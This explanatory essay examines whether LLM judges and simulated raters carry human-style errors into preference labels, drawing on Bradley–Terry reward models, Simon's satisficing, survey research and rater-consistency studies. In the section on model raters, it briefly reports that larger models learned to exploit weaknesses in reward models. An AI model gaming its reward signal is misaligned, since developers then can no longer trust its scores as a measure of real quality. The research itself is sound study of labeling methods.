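# Bounded rationality and LLM-simulated raters: do synthetic preference labels carry human errors?

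## What are preference labels, and what is a rater's error profile?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater preferred. Companies that build large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect large numbers of these labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can choose between two answers. They use the labels to train and test models. The raters were people at first, but many are now language models.

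Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality helps explain the mistakes people make when they rate. Simon, an economist and psychologist, held that an explanation of human choice has to start from the limits on people's information, computation and attention. A rater near the end of a long shift may satisfice, meaning take the first answer that seems good enough, and the labels will then be wrong in partly predictable ways. A language model does not get tired, but it may have picked up the same habits from human writing and, often, human labels. It may also have other habits of its own. Whether either would be a problem depends on what counts as a rater's error.

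### How labels become a score

Developers mainly use preference labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

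Typically, a rater reads a conversation and two candidate replies, then marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work, which has no midpoint and so forces the rater to choose. To fit the reward model, Anthropic used only which reply the rater preferred, not how strongly, as other developers have done. The preferred reply may still be wrong, because the label records only that it was judged better than the other.

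Developers often buy labels from specialist vendors, whose raters follow long instructions that cover many edge cases. Lambert describes a small contract as costing roughly $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, with the early batches most likely to be discarded. Chat products also collect labels from their users. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two replies and asked them to choose one. The public website Arena shows visitors replies from two competing models and also lets them declare a tie.

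The usual way from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the chance that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

With $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ can be any number, this becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Raters split evenly between two answers with equal scores. They choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3.

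The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that puts out a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. For every label, with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, training pushes down the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big).$$

The loss is close to zero when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and it grows roughly linearly with the gap when the model scores the rejected answer higher. Developers mostly train on the data only once, because a second pass risks overfitting.

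The model treats a rater's choice of the lower-scoring answer as an error and assumes that its probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Under this assumption, raters err often on near-ties and seldom on easy pairs, regardless of the order of the answers, the topic or the rater's fatigue. The fitting procedure also treats each label as an independent draw, so two raters who make the same mistake count as two pieces of evidence. Because the model uses one scale for everybody, it can't distinguish a public that splits evenly because half of it loves each answer from a public that can't tell the answers apart. It also can't represent a cycle, in which raters mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair, though it can fit the labels well without the labels being right.

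Suppose raters care about quality $q$ but also give longer answers a bonus, so that they prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $\sigma\big(q_i - q_j + b(\ell_i - \ell_j)\big)$, where $\ell$ is length and $b$ is the size of the bonus. If we define $r = q + b\ell$, this is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with scores $r$, so the reward model will learn $r$, including the length bonus. More labels of the same kind will make its estimate of $r$ more precise without removing the bonus. A habit of favoring whichever answer comes first has a different effect, because position is not a property of either answer. If the developer shuffles the order, this habit only makes the labels noisier and the score gaps smaller.

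*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of a reward model's score by stage. Developers can use the score to rank machine-written answers and then train on the best ones. They can also use it as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is the classic RLHF step. Or they can generate several answers to a user's question and deliver the one with the highest score. In each case, the reward model replaces the rater and applies any errors it learned to answers that no rater saw. For evaluation, developers often skip the reward model and give two systems the same prompts, have raters choose between the answers, and report the share of wins.

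### How language models became raters

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which Zhong and colleagues credit as the first use of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The team wrote a list of principles. They showed a language model a prompt, some of the principles and two answers marked (A) and (B), and asked which answer was better according to those principles. In early versions, they could determine the model's choice by checking whether it gave "A" or "B" the higher probability as its next word. They then trained the reward model on machine labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. Anthropic reported that the resulting assistant was trained without any human data on harmlessness.

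Model-generated labels became common in large part because they are cheaper than human ones. Lambert estimates that a human label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. He reports that early studies, mostly on chat tasks, found that model labels could fully replace human ones, but that later studies with broader tests got their best results by sending the hard pairs to people and the rest to a model.

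Open laboratories show most clearly how far the use of models as raters has gone. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) starts from HelpSteer3, a set of human preference labels, along with part of a public set from Arena and some synthetic safety data. A language model trained with the HelpSteer3 method then acts as the judge. For every pair of answers that the model in training gives to a prompt, the judge reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each answer and ranks them. Sixteen answers would require 120 comparisons, which would cost at least $120 per prompt at human prices. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger models had increasingly learned to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially a smaller one, so NVIDIA built a bigger judge from Ultra. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company trained a new version of that judge, had it compare every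 answer with a fixed one from another open model, and added newly collected preference data.

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has moved further from human raters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers stopped using the conventional reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. Instead, the model in training judges its own attempts against written rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. This requires "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but the model may well overlook the same problems when judging that it overlooks when writing.

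So people still supply labels in the open recipes, but their labels help shape the judge, which produces the signal that the new model learns from.

The closed laboratories publish less. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that Claude uses its current constitution to make several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a disclosure for European regulators, lists preference data and synthetic data but does not state who or what made the preference labels. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names three of the company's earlier models as sources of synthetic data, but gives no share and does not mention preference labels. Lambert concluded at the end of November 2026 that the exact balance of human and machine labels in the latest models is unknown, which makes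 any industry-wide percentage a guess.

Evaluations openly use language models as raters. Anthropic (2026) describes a test of political even-handedness in which one Claude model answers 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics and another Claude model grades the answers. In a test of honesty, an AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behavior.

### Judges and simulated people

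The LLM raters in these documents are all judges: developers ask them which answer is better, or how good an answer is. One can put a different question to the same machine, namely which answer a certain person would prefer. A language model that a researcher asks or trains to answer as a particular person or group would is a simulated person. (Anthropic's tests also include a "simulated user", but that is an AI model playing the other side of a conversation, and it rates nothing.)

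Judging answers and simulating a human reader can call for different choices on the same pair. For example, a question about the dose of a medicine might have one answer that is confident, neatly laid out and wrong, and another that is plain and right. A good judge picks the right answer. A good simulation of a hurried reader with no medical training picks the wrong one whenever that reader would, even though the same choice would be a mistake for a judge.

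In practice, the distinction can blur. NVIDIA's model is still a judge, because it is asked which response is better, but it learned what "better" means partly from human labels. Where those labels favor neatness over accuracy, training pushes the model toward the same preference.

### The error profile

A rater's label for a pair $x$ is an error if it differs from the right label. We assume every pair has a right label and leave open for now where it comes from. Let $e_k(x, c)$ equal 1 if rater $k$, working under conditions $c$, gives the wrong label, and 0 if not. A rater's error profile describes $e_k$ in five parts.

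| Part | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | How often $e_k$ is 1 | The rater errs on 25 pairs in 100 |
| Location | On which pairs $e_k$ is 1 | The errors fall on long technical answers |
| Direction | What the answers that win by mistake have in common | They are longer than the answers they beat |
| Conditions | How $e_k$ changes with $c$ while the pair stays the same | The verdict flips when the answers trade places |
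| Sharing | How often other raters err on the same pairs | Two raters fall for the same confident falsehood |

An accuracy figure gives the first row and leaves the other four blank. Take three raters who are each right 75% of the time, and let the majority decide. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 = 0.844.$$

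If three raters are each right on 75% of items and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right on 84.4%. If all three always err on the same items, the majority is right on only 75%, no better than a single rater. The majority does worse than a single rater if errors always come in pairs, because the two wrong raters outvote the third. Each rater still errs on a quarter of the items, but the majority is wrong on 37.5% of them and right on 62.5%. If no two raters ever err on the same item, the majority is always right. A panel of three LLM judges with 75% accuracy each could therefore be right on anywhere from 62.5% to 100% of items, depending on how their errors overlap.

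The location and direction of errors matter in a similar way for a single rater. Suppose one rater has a 25% chance of picking the worse answer in any pair, while another always picks the longer answer, which is the worse one in a quarter of the pairs. Both are 75% accurate. Taking the majority of five independent labels per pair raises accuracy to almost 90% with raters of the first kind, but leaves it at 75% with raters of the second kind because they all make the same errors. A reward model trained on the second kind's labels will learn to score longer answers higher.

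Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. People make more errors, but in no consistent direction, whereas models make fewer errors and keep repeating the same kind. This is a practitioner's summary, and Simon's theory gives some reason to doubt that human labels have low bias. If most raters take the same shortcut when time is short, the shortcut will bias their labels in the same direction.

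### Two ways for a profile to be wrong

An LLM rater's error profile can be criticized for differing from that of human raters. Testing this requires comparing the two profiles part by part, since an equal error rate alone does not make them match. The quality of the human labels does not matter for this comparison, because the goal is to reproduce them.

One can also fault a label for leading away from what people would want on reflection, if they had the time, facts and patience to compare both answers properly. On this view, human labels are only evidence about the right answer. The standard is harder to apply because nobody can observe reflection directly, so researchers use stand-ins such as checkable facts or the verdicts of unhurried experts.

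A rater may pass one test and fail the other. Suppose 40% of hurried readers choose the neat answer with the wrong dose. An LLM rater that also chooses it 40% of the time matches their error rate on this item, but its labels are a poor guide to what they need. A rater that checks the dose and gets it right every time is a better guide, though it doesn't reproduce the readers' errors. A rater can also fail both tests, for example by favoring answers in its own style when people don't share that preference and have no reason to acquire it.

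The right test for a simulated rater depends on how its labels will be used. A company forecasting how customers will respond to a new assistant needs labels that reproduce human judgments, including the mistakes. A company training the assistant mostly needs labels that identify the better answer. If it gets those labels from simulated people, the more accurately they imitate real people, the more closely the reward model will reproduce human errors, such as preferring an answer that gives the wrong dose.

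## What did Simon mean by satisficing, and what does it predict about a rater?

The idea of satisficing goes back to Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Simon wanted to replace the "economic man" of economic theory with a chooser who has only the information and computing power that real people have. Economic man knows what each option could lead to and how likely each consequence is, and can rank all the consequences on one scale. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations when a choice is at all complex. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, trace the phrase "bounded rationality" to a book Simon published in 1957.

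### Simon's model

Simon's main simplification is to give an outcome a payoff of 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it isn't. In his example, a person selling a house regards only offers of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. That threshold is the seller's aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology.

An obvious objection is that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replied that offers often come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He added that two values can be a fair approximation if extra money above some level matters little. His first reply doesn't apply much to a rater, because both answers stay on the screen. Only the effort of reading and checking keeps the rater from comparing them fully.

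The chooser in Simon's model examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. If the options have values $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ in the order of examination and the aspiration level is $a$, the chooser stops at the first $i$ for which $v_i \geq a$. This can save a lot of work. Simon tried a similar procedure on two chess positions from the middle of a game. Eight moves by each player allow roughly $10^{24}$ legal continuations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 because he was looking for a good move instead of the best one.

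In this model, the order in which a person considers options determines which of several satisfactory ones they choose. Simon admitted that he had no theory of the order in which a chess player considers moves. In a house sale, the order depends on when buyers arrive. For preference labels, the screen layout probably mostly determines the order, since most raters will start with the answer on the left or at the top.

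The aspiration level rises when the chooser finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. Simon called this a "vague principle". As the level falls, the chooser will eventually find something acceptable. A persistent chooser might instead keep the same level and look for more options. A rater usually can't ask for a third answer and so can only lower the level.

Simon calculated that the house seller should ideally accept an offer on any given day if it beats the price they can expect by waiting, assuming they also set their later standards correctly. Calculating that expected price requires the probabilities of all future offers. A seller who doesn't know them can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, until one meets it.

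Simon also allowed for several standards. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige but have no way to weigh one against another. An option is then satisfactory if $V_i \geq k_i$ for every attribute $i$, where $V_i$ is how well it does on that attribute and $k_i$ is the minimum. A rater might similarly require that an answer be accurate enough, clear enough and polite enough. If two answers meet all three standards, such a rater has no reason to prefer the more accurate one. A reward model trained on the labels gives each answer a single score, which implies trade-offs that the rater may never have made.

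### Do people choose this way?

It is hard to tell from choices alone whether someone is satisficing. Dean (2017) explains why in lecture slides called *Search and Satisficing*. If people always examine options in the same order, a satisficer's choices fit a stable ranking just as well as a maximizer's do. If the order can vary freely, satisficing can explain any choices, because one can always suppose that every option was good enough and that the person saw the chosen one first. Preference labels recorded without the order of the answers have the same problem.

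In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) recorded how people's choices changed as they thought. Students at New York University chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written in words as a calculation such as "four plus eight minus four". The calculations had three or seven operations. Because people prefer more money, the experimenters knew the right answer was the largest sum, but the students had to work through the calculations to find it.

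In a version with no time limit, 22 students missed the best option in almost 38% of rounds. The rate was 7% with ten simple sums and 65% with forty complicated ones. In the main experiment, 76 students had two minutes and could change their selection at any point. Their pay depended on what they had selected at a random moment they didn't know in advance, so they had a reason to keep their current favorite selected.

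Caplin and colleagues found that 68 of the 76 moved from worse to better options far more consistently than chance, as expected if they worked out the sums one at a time. They also tended to stop once they had selected a sum above a certain value. With ten options, this value was about $9.50 for simple sums and $6.40 for complicated ones. A fixed stopping value for each condition correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with simple sums and 78% with complicated ones, compared with 50% for arbitrary stopping.

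The position of an option on the screen mattered too. About half the students searched mostly from top to bottom and did worse when the best sum was near the bottom. With complicated sums, they also passed over a better option higher up in about 42% of cases, so they were probably skimming as well as stopping early.

The experimenters tested the rival idea that students looked at every option but miscalculated. This idea fit the data only if the errors were very large, and even then it predicted better performance on the big, complicated sets than the students achieved. It was also inconsistent with how rarely they switched to a worse option. This is good evidence for satisficing when the standard is a sum of money. Preference labels involve two options instead of ten or more, and it is less clear what "good enough" means for an explanation of tax law.

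In the experiment, students often passed over an option only because they had never worked it out. Caplin and Dean (2011) argue more generally, in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, that a choice reveals a preference only if the chooser has examined the alternatives. A preference label may therefore not record a preference if the rater hasn't examined the alternatives.

### From choices to survey answers

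Jon Krosnick, a psychologist who studies survey methods, applied Simon's idea to questionnaires, which Simon hadn't discussed. To answer a question well, a person has to understand it, recall relevant information, form a judgment and report it. Krosnick (1991) proposed in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* that when this takes a lot of effort, some people give a merely satisfactory answer.

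Under weak satisficing, people go through all four steps but carelessly, and tend to stop at the first acceptable answer. Under strong satisficing, they skip recall and judgment and pick an answer that looks reasonable. Both should be more common when the task is difficult and when the respondent is less able or less motivated to do it. Krosnick listed six shortcuts, most of which have a plausible counterpart in preference labeling.

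| Shortcut in a survey | Usual form | Possible counterpart in preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the first reasonable option | Weak | The answer read first wins too often |
| Agreeing with a statement | Weak or strong | The rater confirms a verdict that somebody else suggested |
| Endorsing the status quo | Strong | The rater favors the familiar style of answer |
| Rating different things alike | Strong | Nearly every pair gets "slightly better" |
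| Saying "don't know" | Strong | The rater declares too many ties |
| Flipping a mental coin | Strong | The label has nothing to do with the answers |

These shortcuts would damage the labels in different ways. If 10% of labels are coin flips, about 5% will be wrong even on the easiest pairs. A rater who takes the first reasonable answer will get easy pairs right as long as the worse answer is clearly unacceptable.

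An early test by Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, used a survey in which Americans rated the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners. Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and people with less education distinguished less between them. Giving similar ratings to everything also distorted the findings. Conformity and independence values correlated at only −0.12 in the full sample, but the correlation reached −0.47 as the researchers removed people who gave mostly identical ratings. One prediction failed. Parents distinguished no more between the qualities than people without children did, even though the topic should have been more important to them. Some people may really think that all 13 matter equally, so identical ratings are only a rough sign of satisficing.

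There is much more evidence on response order. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) pooled 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys. Each question had two possible answers, which interviewers read in one order to half the sample and in reverse to the rest. On average, people chose an option 2.19 percentage points more often when it was read last. The difference was 2.89 points among people who hadn't finished high school and 0.57 among those with some college education. Harder wording made the effect larger, mostly among people with less education, which fits the idea that difficulty and ability interact.

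Holbrook and colleagues argue that people who take the first acceptable option can still favor the last one they hear, because they have no time to think about the first option before the interviewer reads the second. On their account, the last option heard is the first to get proper consideration. This is plausible, but researchers have to settle the likely order of consideration before looking at the results, or the theory could explain an effect in either direction. That order is hard to predict for a rater comparing two long answers on a screen, who probably reads the left one first but may remember the right one better when choosing.

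Fatigue had a small effect. Each earlier question in the survey added about 0.03 points to the advantage of the last option, so 50 more questions would add about 1.5 points. Experiments with 20 or fewer earlier questions showed no detectable relationship. The students doing sums in New York also showed no sign of getting worse over a session of about an hour.

Letting raters declare a tie, as the website Arena does, means they don't have to guess when they have no preference, but it also lets them avoid the effort of choosing. In nine experiments reported in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, people with the least education were the most likely to choose a "no opinion" option. Some of them may have had an opinion that they would have reported with a little more effort. Removing the tie option doesn't necessarily recover such opinions, because the same people can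 answer at random.

### A worked example

Suppose the qualities of two answers, $q_1$ and $q_2$, are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The rater reads the first answer and accepts it if its quality is at least $a = 0.6$. Otherwise the rater reads the second and picks the better of the two. The rater judges quality perfectly, so any error comes from stopping early.

The first answer wins if it passes the standard, which happens 40% of the time. It also wins if it fails but the second is even worse, which happens $0.6^2/2 = 18\%$ of the time. So

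$$P(\text{first wins}) = (1-a) + \frac{a^2}{2} = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58.$$

The label is wrong if the first answer passes and the second is better still:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{(1-a)^2}{2} = \frac{0.4^2}{2} = 0.08.$$

All the errors fall on one kind of pair.

| First answer | Second answer | Share of pairs | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 or above | 0.6 or above | 16% | 50% |
| 0.6 or above | Below 0.6 | 24% | 0% |
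| Below 0.6 | 0.6 or above | 24% | 0% |
| Below 0.6 | Below 0.6 | 36% | 0% |

This rater is right 92% of the time but can't tell which of two good answers is better. Shuffling the order of the answers would only make its labels on such pairs random. If the rater saw every pair twice, once in each order, its verdict would change on exactly the 16% of pairs in which both answers pass.

Since every error favors the first answer, the error rate equals the first answer's share of wins minus 50%. A developer who randomizes the order could in principle calculate the error rate from the labels, but only if raters make no other position-dependent mistakes. In this example, an answer wins 58% of the time when it comes first and 42% when it comes second, a difference of 16 points. The average difference in the telephone surveys was about 2 points, so either far fewer people were satisficing in this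 way or their standards were much higher.

Errors rise quickly as the standard falls. At $a = 0.3$, the first answer wins 74.5% of the time and 24.5% of labels are wrong.

Better answers have the same effect if the rater's standard doesn't change. Suppose the developer improves the model so that qualities are uniform between 0.2 and 1. Half of all answers now pass 0.6, and 12.5% of labels are wrong. With qualities between 0.4 and 1, 22% of labels are wrong. Once all answers pass 0.6, the first one always wins, so half the labels are wrong and each label reflects only the order in which the rater read the answers. Simon's principle of adjustment would prevent this if raters raised their standard in step with the answers. If they always accept just the top 40%, the error rate stays at 8%. Whether raters adjust that fast is an empirical question that is important for companies whose models keep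 improving.

### When is good enough good enough?

The rater in the example may be behaving quite sensibly. Dean treats the decision to stop as a trade-off between the cost of looking at another option, $k$, and the chance that it will be better. If $f$ is the distribution of qualities, the best standard $u^*$ solves

$$k = \int_{u^*}^{\infty} (u - u^*)\, f(u)\, du.$$

The right-hand side is the expected gain from one more look. For qualities uniform between 0 and 1, it equals $(1-u^*)^2/2$. A standard of 0.6 is therefore optimal for someone to whom reading the second answer costs as much as 0.08 units of quality are worth. If the cost doubles to 0.16, the best standard drops to about 0.43 and the error rate rises to 16%. (That the error rate equals the cost is a quirk of the uniform distribution.)

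How much reading is worthwhile depends on what the rater stands to gain. A user choosing an answer for their own use is worse off if they pick the worse one. A contractor paid a fixed fee per label may lose nothing by doing so, in which case even a short read takes more effort than it is worth to them. The developer, who will use the label to train a model for many people, would want the contractor to read for much longer than the contractor has reason to.

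People don't seem to follow the optimal rule exactly. The rule implies that the standard should not depend on the number of options, but Caplin and colleagues found higher standards in larger sets. It also implies that their students should have lowered their standards during each two-minute round, because later changes of mind were less likely to affect the payment, but there was no evidence that they did. The experimenters suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb that works tolerably well in many settings, which was Simon's original idea.

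The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that such rules can beat more elaborate methods. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) distinguish risk, where the chooser knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where the chooser can't list everything that might happen, so nobody can calculate the best option. Satisficing usually does worse than optimizing under risk. But they argue that it can outperform complex strategies, including the ones economists regard as rational, under uncertainty or when a problem is too large to solve, as chess is. This might be partly because a method that weighs every factor has to estimate every factor, and bad estimates can do more harm than leaving factors out.

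This argument has some force for preference labels. The worked example assumes that reading an answer reveals its quality, but a rater may read two long answers about a rare disease and still not know which is right. When quality is hard to judge, a rater who checks one decisive thing, such as whether code runs, may do better than one who weighs ten impressions. This supports judging each answer by a simple standard, but it doesn't justify ignoring the second answer when the rater has both, and all the errors in the example come from ignoring it.

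Artinger and colleagues also contrast Simon with the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who, on their reading, treated departures from the rational model as flaws in people's thinking. For Simon, someone with limited information and a hard task can satisfice without being irrational. A developer who takes Simon's view would look at the length of the answers and the terms of the contract before questioning the rater's competence.

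### Three rival accounts

The Bradley–Terry model offers another explanation for wrong labels, attributing them to noise that depends only on the gap in quality between the two answers. Errors in the satisficing example also become rarer as the gap grows. About 20% of labels are wrong when the two answers are almost equally good, 12.5% when they differ by 0.2, and none when they differ by 0.4 or more. A graph of errors against the gap could therefore easily be mistaken for Bradley–Terry noise. Holding the gap fixed and varying the overall quality would distinguish the two explanations. The satisficer is always right about answers of quality 0.2 and 0.4, but is wrong half the time about answers of quality 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the order. The Bradley–Terry model predicts the same error rate for both pairs.

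Rational inattention starts from the idea that people decide how much attention to pay by weighing its cost against its benefit. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, measure attention by how much it reduces the chooser's uncertainty, and let the chooser decide what to learn about. They show that the best strategy leads to choosing option $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{(v_i + \alpha_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{(v_j + \alpha_j)/\lambda}},$$

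where $v_i$ is the option's true payoff, $\lambda$ is the cost of information, and $\alpha_i$ reflects how promising the option looked beforehand. If the options look equally promising, the $\alpha$ terms cancel. For two answers, this leaves the Bradley–Terry model with a noise level set by $\lambda$. So costly attention alone doesn't produce any bias toward the first answer or the longer one.

The bias comes from what the rater believes before reading closely. Length, formatting and position are visible at a glance. Let $p$ be the share of all pairs in which a rater chooses the longer answer. In this model, $\alpha_i$ equals $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the option's overall share of choices, so the odds of choosing the longer answer in any particular pair are

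$$\frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{(v_{\text{long}} - v_{\text{short}})/\lambda}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.7 and the shorter answer is better by 1. The rater wrongly chooses the longer one 24% of the time if $\lambda = 0.5$, 46% if $\lambda = 1$ and 59% if $\lambda = 2$. For simplicity, $p$ is the same in all three cases. In the full model, Matějka and McKay find that the chooser relies more on prior beliefs as information becomes harder to acquire. Unlike a satisficer, this rater has no fixed standard, and finds two excellent answers no harder to compare than two poor ones with the same difference in quality.

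The drift-diffusion model describes the decision as it unfolds. A chooser accumulates noisy evidence about which option is better until the total crosses a threshold in one direction or the other. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a simple version in which evidence moves at an average rate $d$, equal to the difference in value between the options, and the thresholds are at $b$ and $-b$. The probability of choosing the first option and the average decision time $T$ are

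$$P(\text{first}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bd}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{b}{d}\tanh(bd),$$

and when $d = 0$ the average time is $b^2$. The choice probabilities again match the Bradley–Terry model, but now there is also a prediction about time. With $b = 1$, a tie takes 1 unit of time on average, a pair with $d = 1$ takes 0.76, and a pair with $d = 2$ takes 0.48. Close calls are slow and often wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 cuts the time for the pair with $d = 1$ from 0.76 to 0.23, and the better option wins 73% of the time instead of 88%.

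Satisficing and drift-diffusion predict nearly opposite relationships between time and errors. In the worked example, the rater reads only one answer for 40% of the labels, and 20% of these labels are wrong. The other 60% take twice as much reading and contain no errors. Lower accuracy among slow labels would favor drift-diffusion, while satisficing would be favored if the quick labels were less accurate and mostly chose the answer on the left.

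One difficulty with this test is that the drift-diffusion model adds a fixed time for taking in the options, which the 2024 paper assumes is the same for every pair. That assumption is reasonable for a choice between two snacks but unrealistic for answers that range from one line to several pages, so a fair comparison would have to account for length.

Real raters may also combine these processes. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose between options under time pressure and found that the rule people used to stop searching had features of both optimal search and satisficing. People also looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices. The predictions below are for each account on its own. Time pressure, fatigue and pay have no effect under Bradley–Terry noise unless one adds an assumption about how they change the amount of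 noise.

| Change | Satisficing | Bradley–Terry noise | Rational inattention | Drift-diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers trade places | The verdict flips if both answers pass the standard | No effect beyond chance | The verdict shifts only if the rater expects one position to be better | No effect if the rater starts out neutral |
| The quality gap widens | Errors fall, and disappear once the worse answer always fails the standard | Errors fall smoothly | Errors fall, but slowly where habit favors the worse answer | Errors fall and decisions get faster |
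| Both answers improve equally | Errors rise unless the standard rises too | No effect | No effect if the rater's habits stay the same | No effect |
| Time pressure increases | The standard falls and the answer read first wins more often | No prediction | The rater relies more on habit | Choices get faster and less consistent, with no lean toward either position |
| The rater gets tired | The standard falls, with more ties and coin flips | No prediction | The rater relies more on habit if attention becomes costlier | Errors rise, and choices get faster if the threshold falls or slower if the evidence gets weaker |
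| Pay depends on accuracy | The standard rises and the answer read first loses some of its advantage | No prediction | The rater pays more attention and relies less on habit | Choices get slower and more consistent |

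## Do the people who label AI answers satisfice?

Most preference data can't show whether raters satisfice, because each rater sees each pair only once. If a rater preferred the answer on the left, nobody knows whether they would still have preferred it on the right, or after reading for another minute. Researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence, so they have looked for people who happened to score the same thing twice, secretly swapped raters' choices, and given people a few minutes to check answers already known to be right or wrong. The results show that raters are often inconsistent and fairly easy to fool, but it is harder to show that this happens because they settle for an answer that seems good enough.

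### Scoring the same thing twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many responses in RLHF data are not preferences. They start from a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were only weakly correlated. Many people apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, giving a response known as a non-attitude.

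A satisficing rater and a rater with no opinion (a "non-attitude") can produce the same bad label. More time or better pay should help the satisficer, who would form a preference after reading properly, but not the rater with a non-attitude, who would have no preference however long they read.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, they score how harmful a request to a chatbot is. In both, the rater judges one item instead of choosing between two answers, so the scores are not preference labels. A rater whose scores drift by 20 points from one day to the next may still prefer the same answer on both days.

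To find near-repeats, the researchers used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers and measured how close the lists were. They then looked for cases where the same person had scored two similar items at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity required (1 = identical) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
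| Pairs scored at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| The median rater's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These rates are weaker evidence than they look. In PRISM, the search matched prompts but not replies. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same reply, and people have good reason to score different replies differently. A robustness check at the same threshold gives a rate of 54.9%, but it uses a pool of 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and the difference is not explained. The median of 56.4% probably comes from the larger pool.

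People with stable opinions still won't put a slider in exactly the same place twice. If each score varies around the person's opinion with a standard deviation of 8 points, about 18% of repeated scores will differ by 15 or more, so a rate of 19.9% needn't mean much by itself. The size of the gaps is more informative. This variation would produce an average gap of about 20 points among pairs that differ by at least 15 points. In the 44 strictest PRISM cases, where the prompt, reply and model were all identical, the average gap was 35 points and the largest was 90.

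The PluriHarms rate comes from only seven pairs of requests, and the researchers thought raters should score the two requests differently in four of those pairs. For example, one request asks how a school records grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps. In these four pairs, scores differed by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers expected in about 106 of the 392 comparisons. The count of 240 includes these sensible judgments, and without them the rate falls from 35.7% to about 20%.

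The other three pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, are a better test. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. The figure was 5% for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One person scored the first reactor request 100 and the second 0.

However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. One reactor request includes the phrase "ignoring alarms", while the other is for a plan to "maximize reactor power output". The first sounds more like sabotage, and raters scored it 15 points higher on average, so some of them may have been reading closely.

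### What kind of inconsistency?

The researchers sorted the 44 strictest PRISM cases into four types. In their scheme, a constructed preference is a judgment the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
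| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

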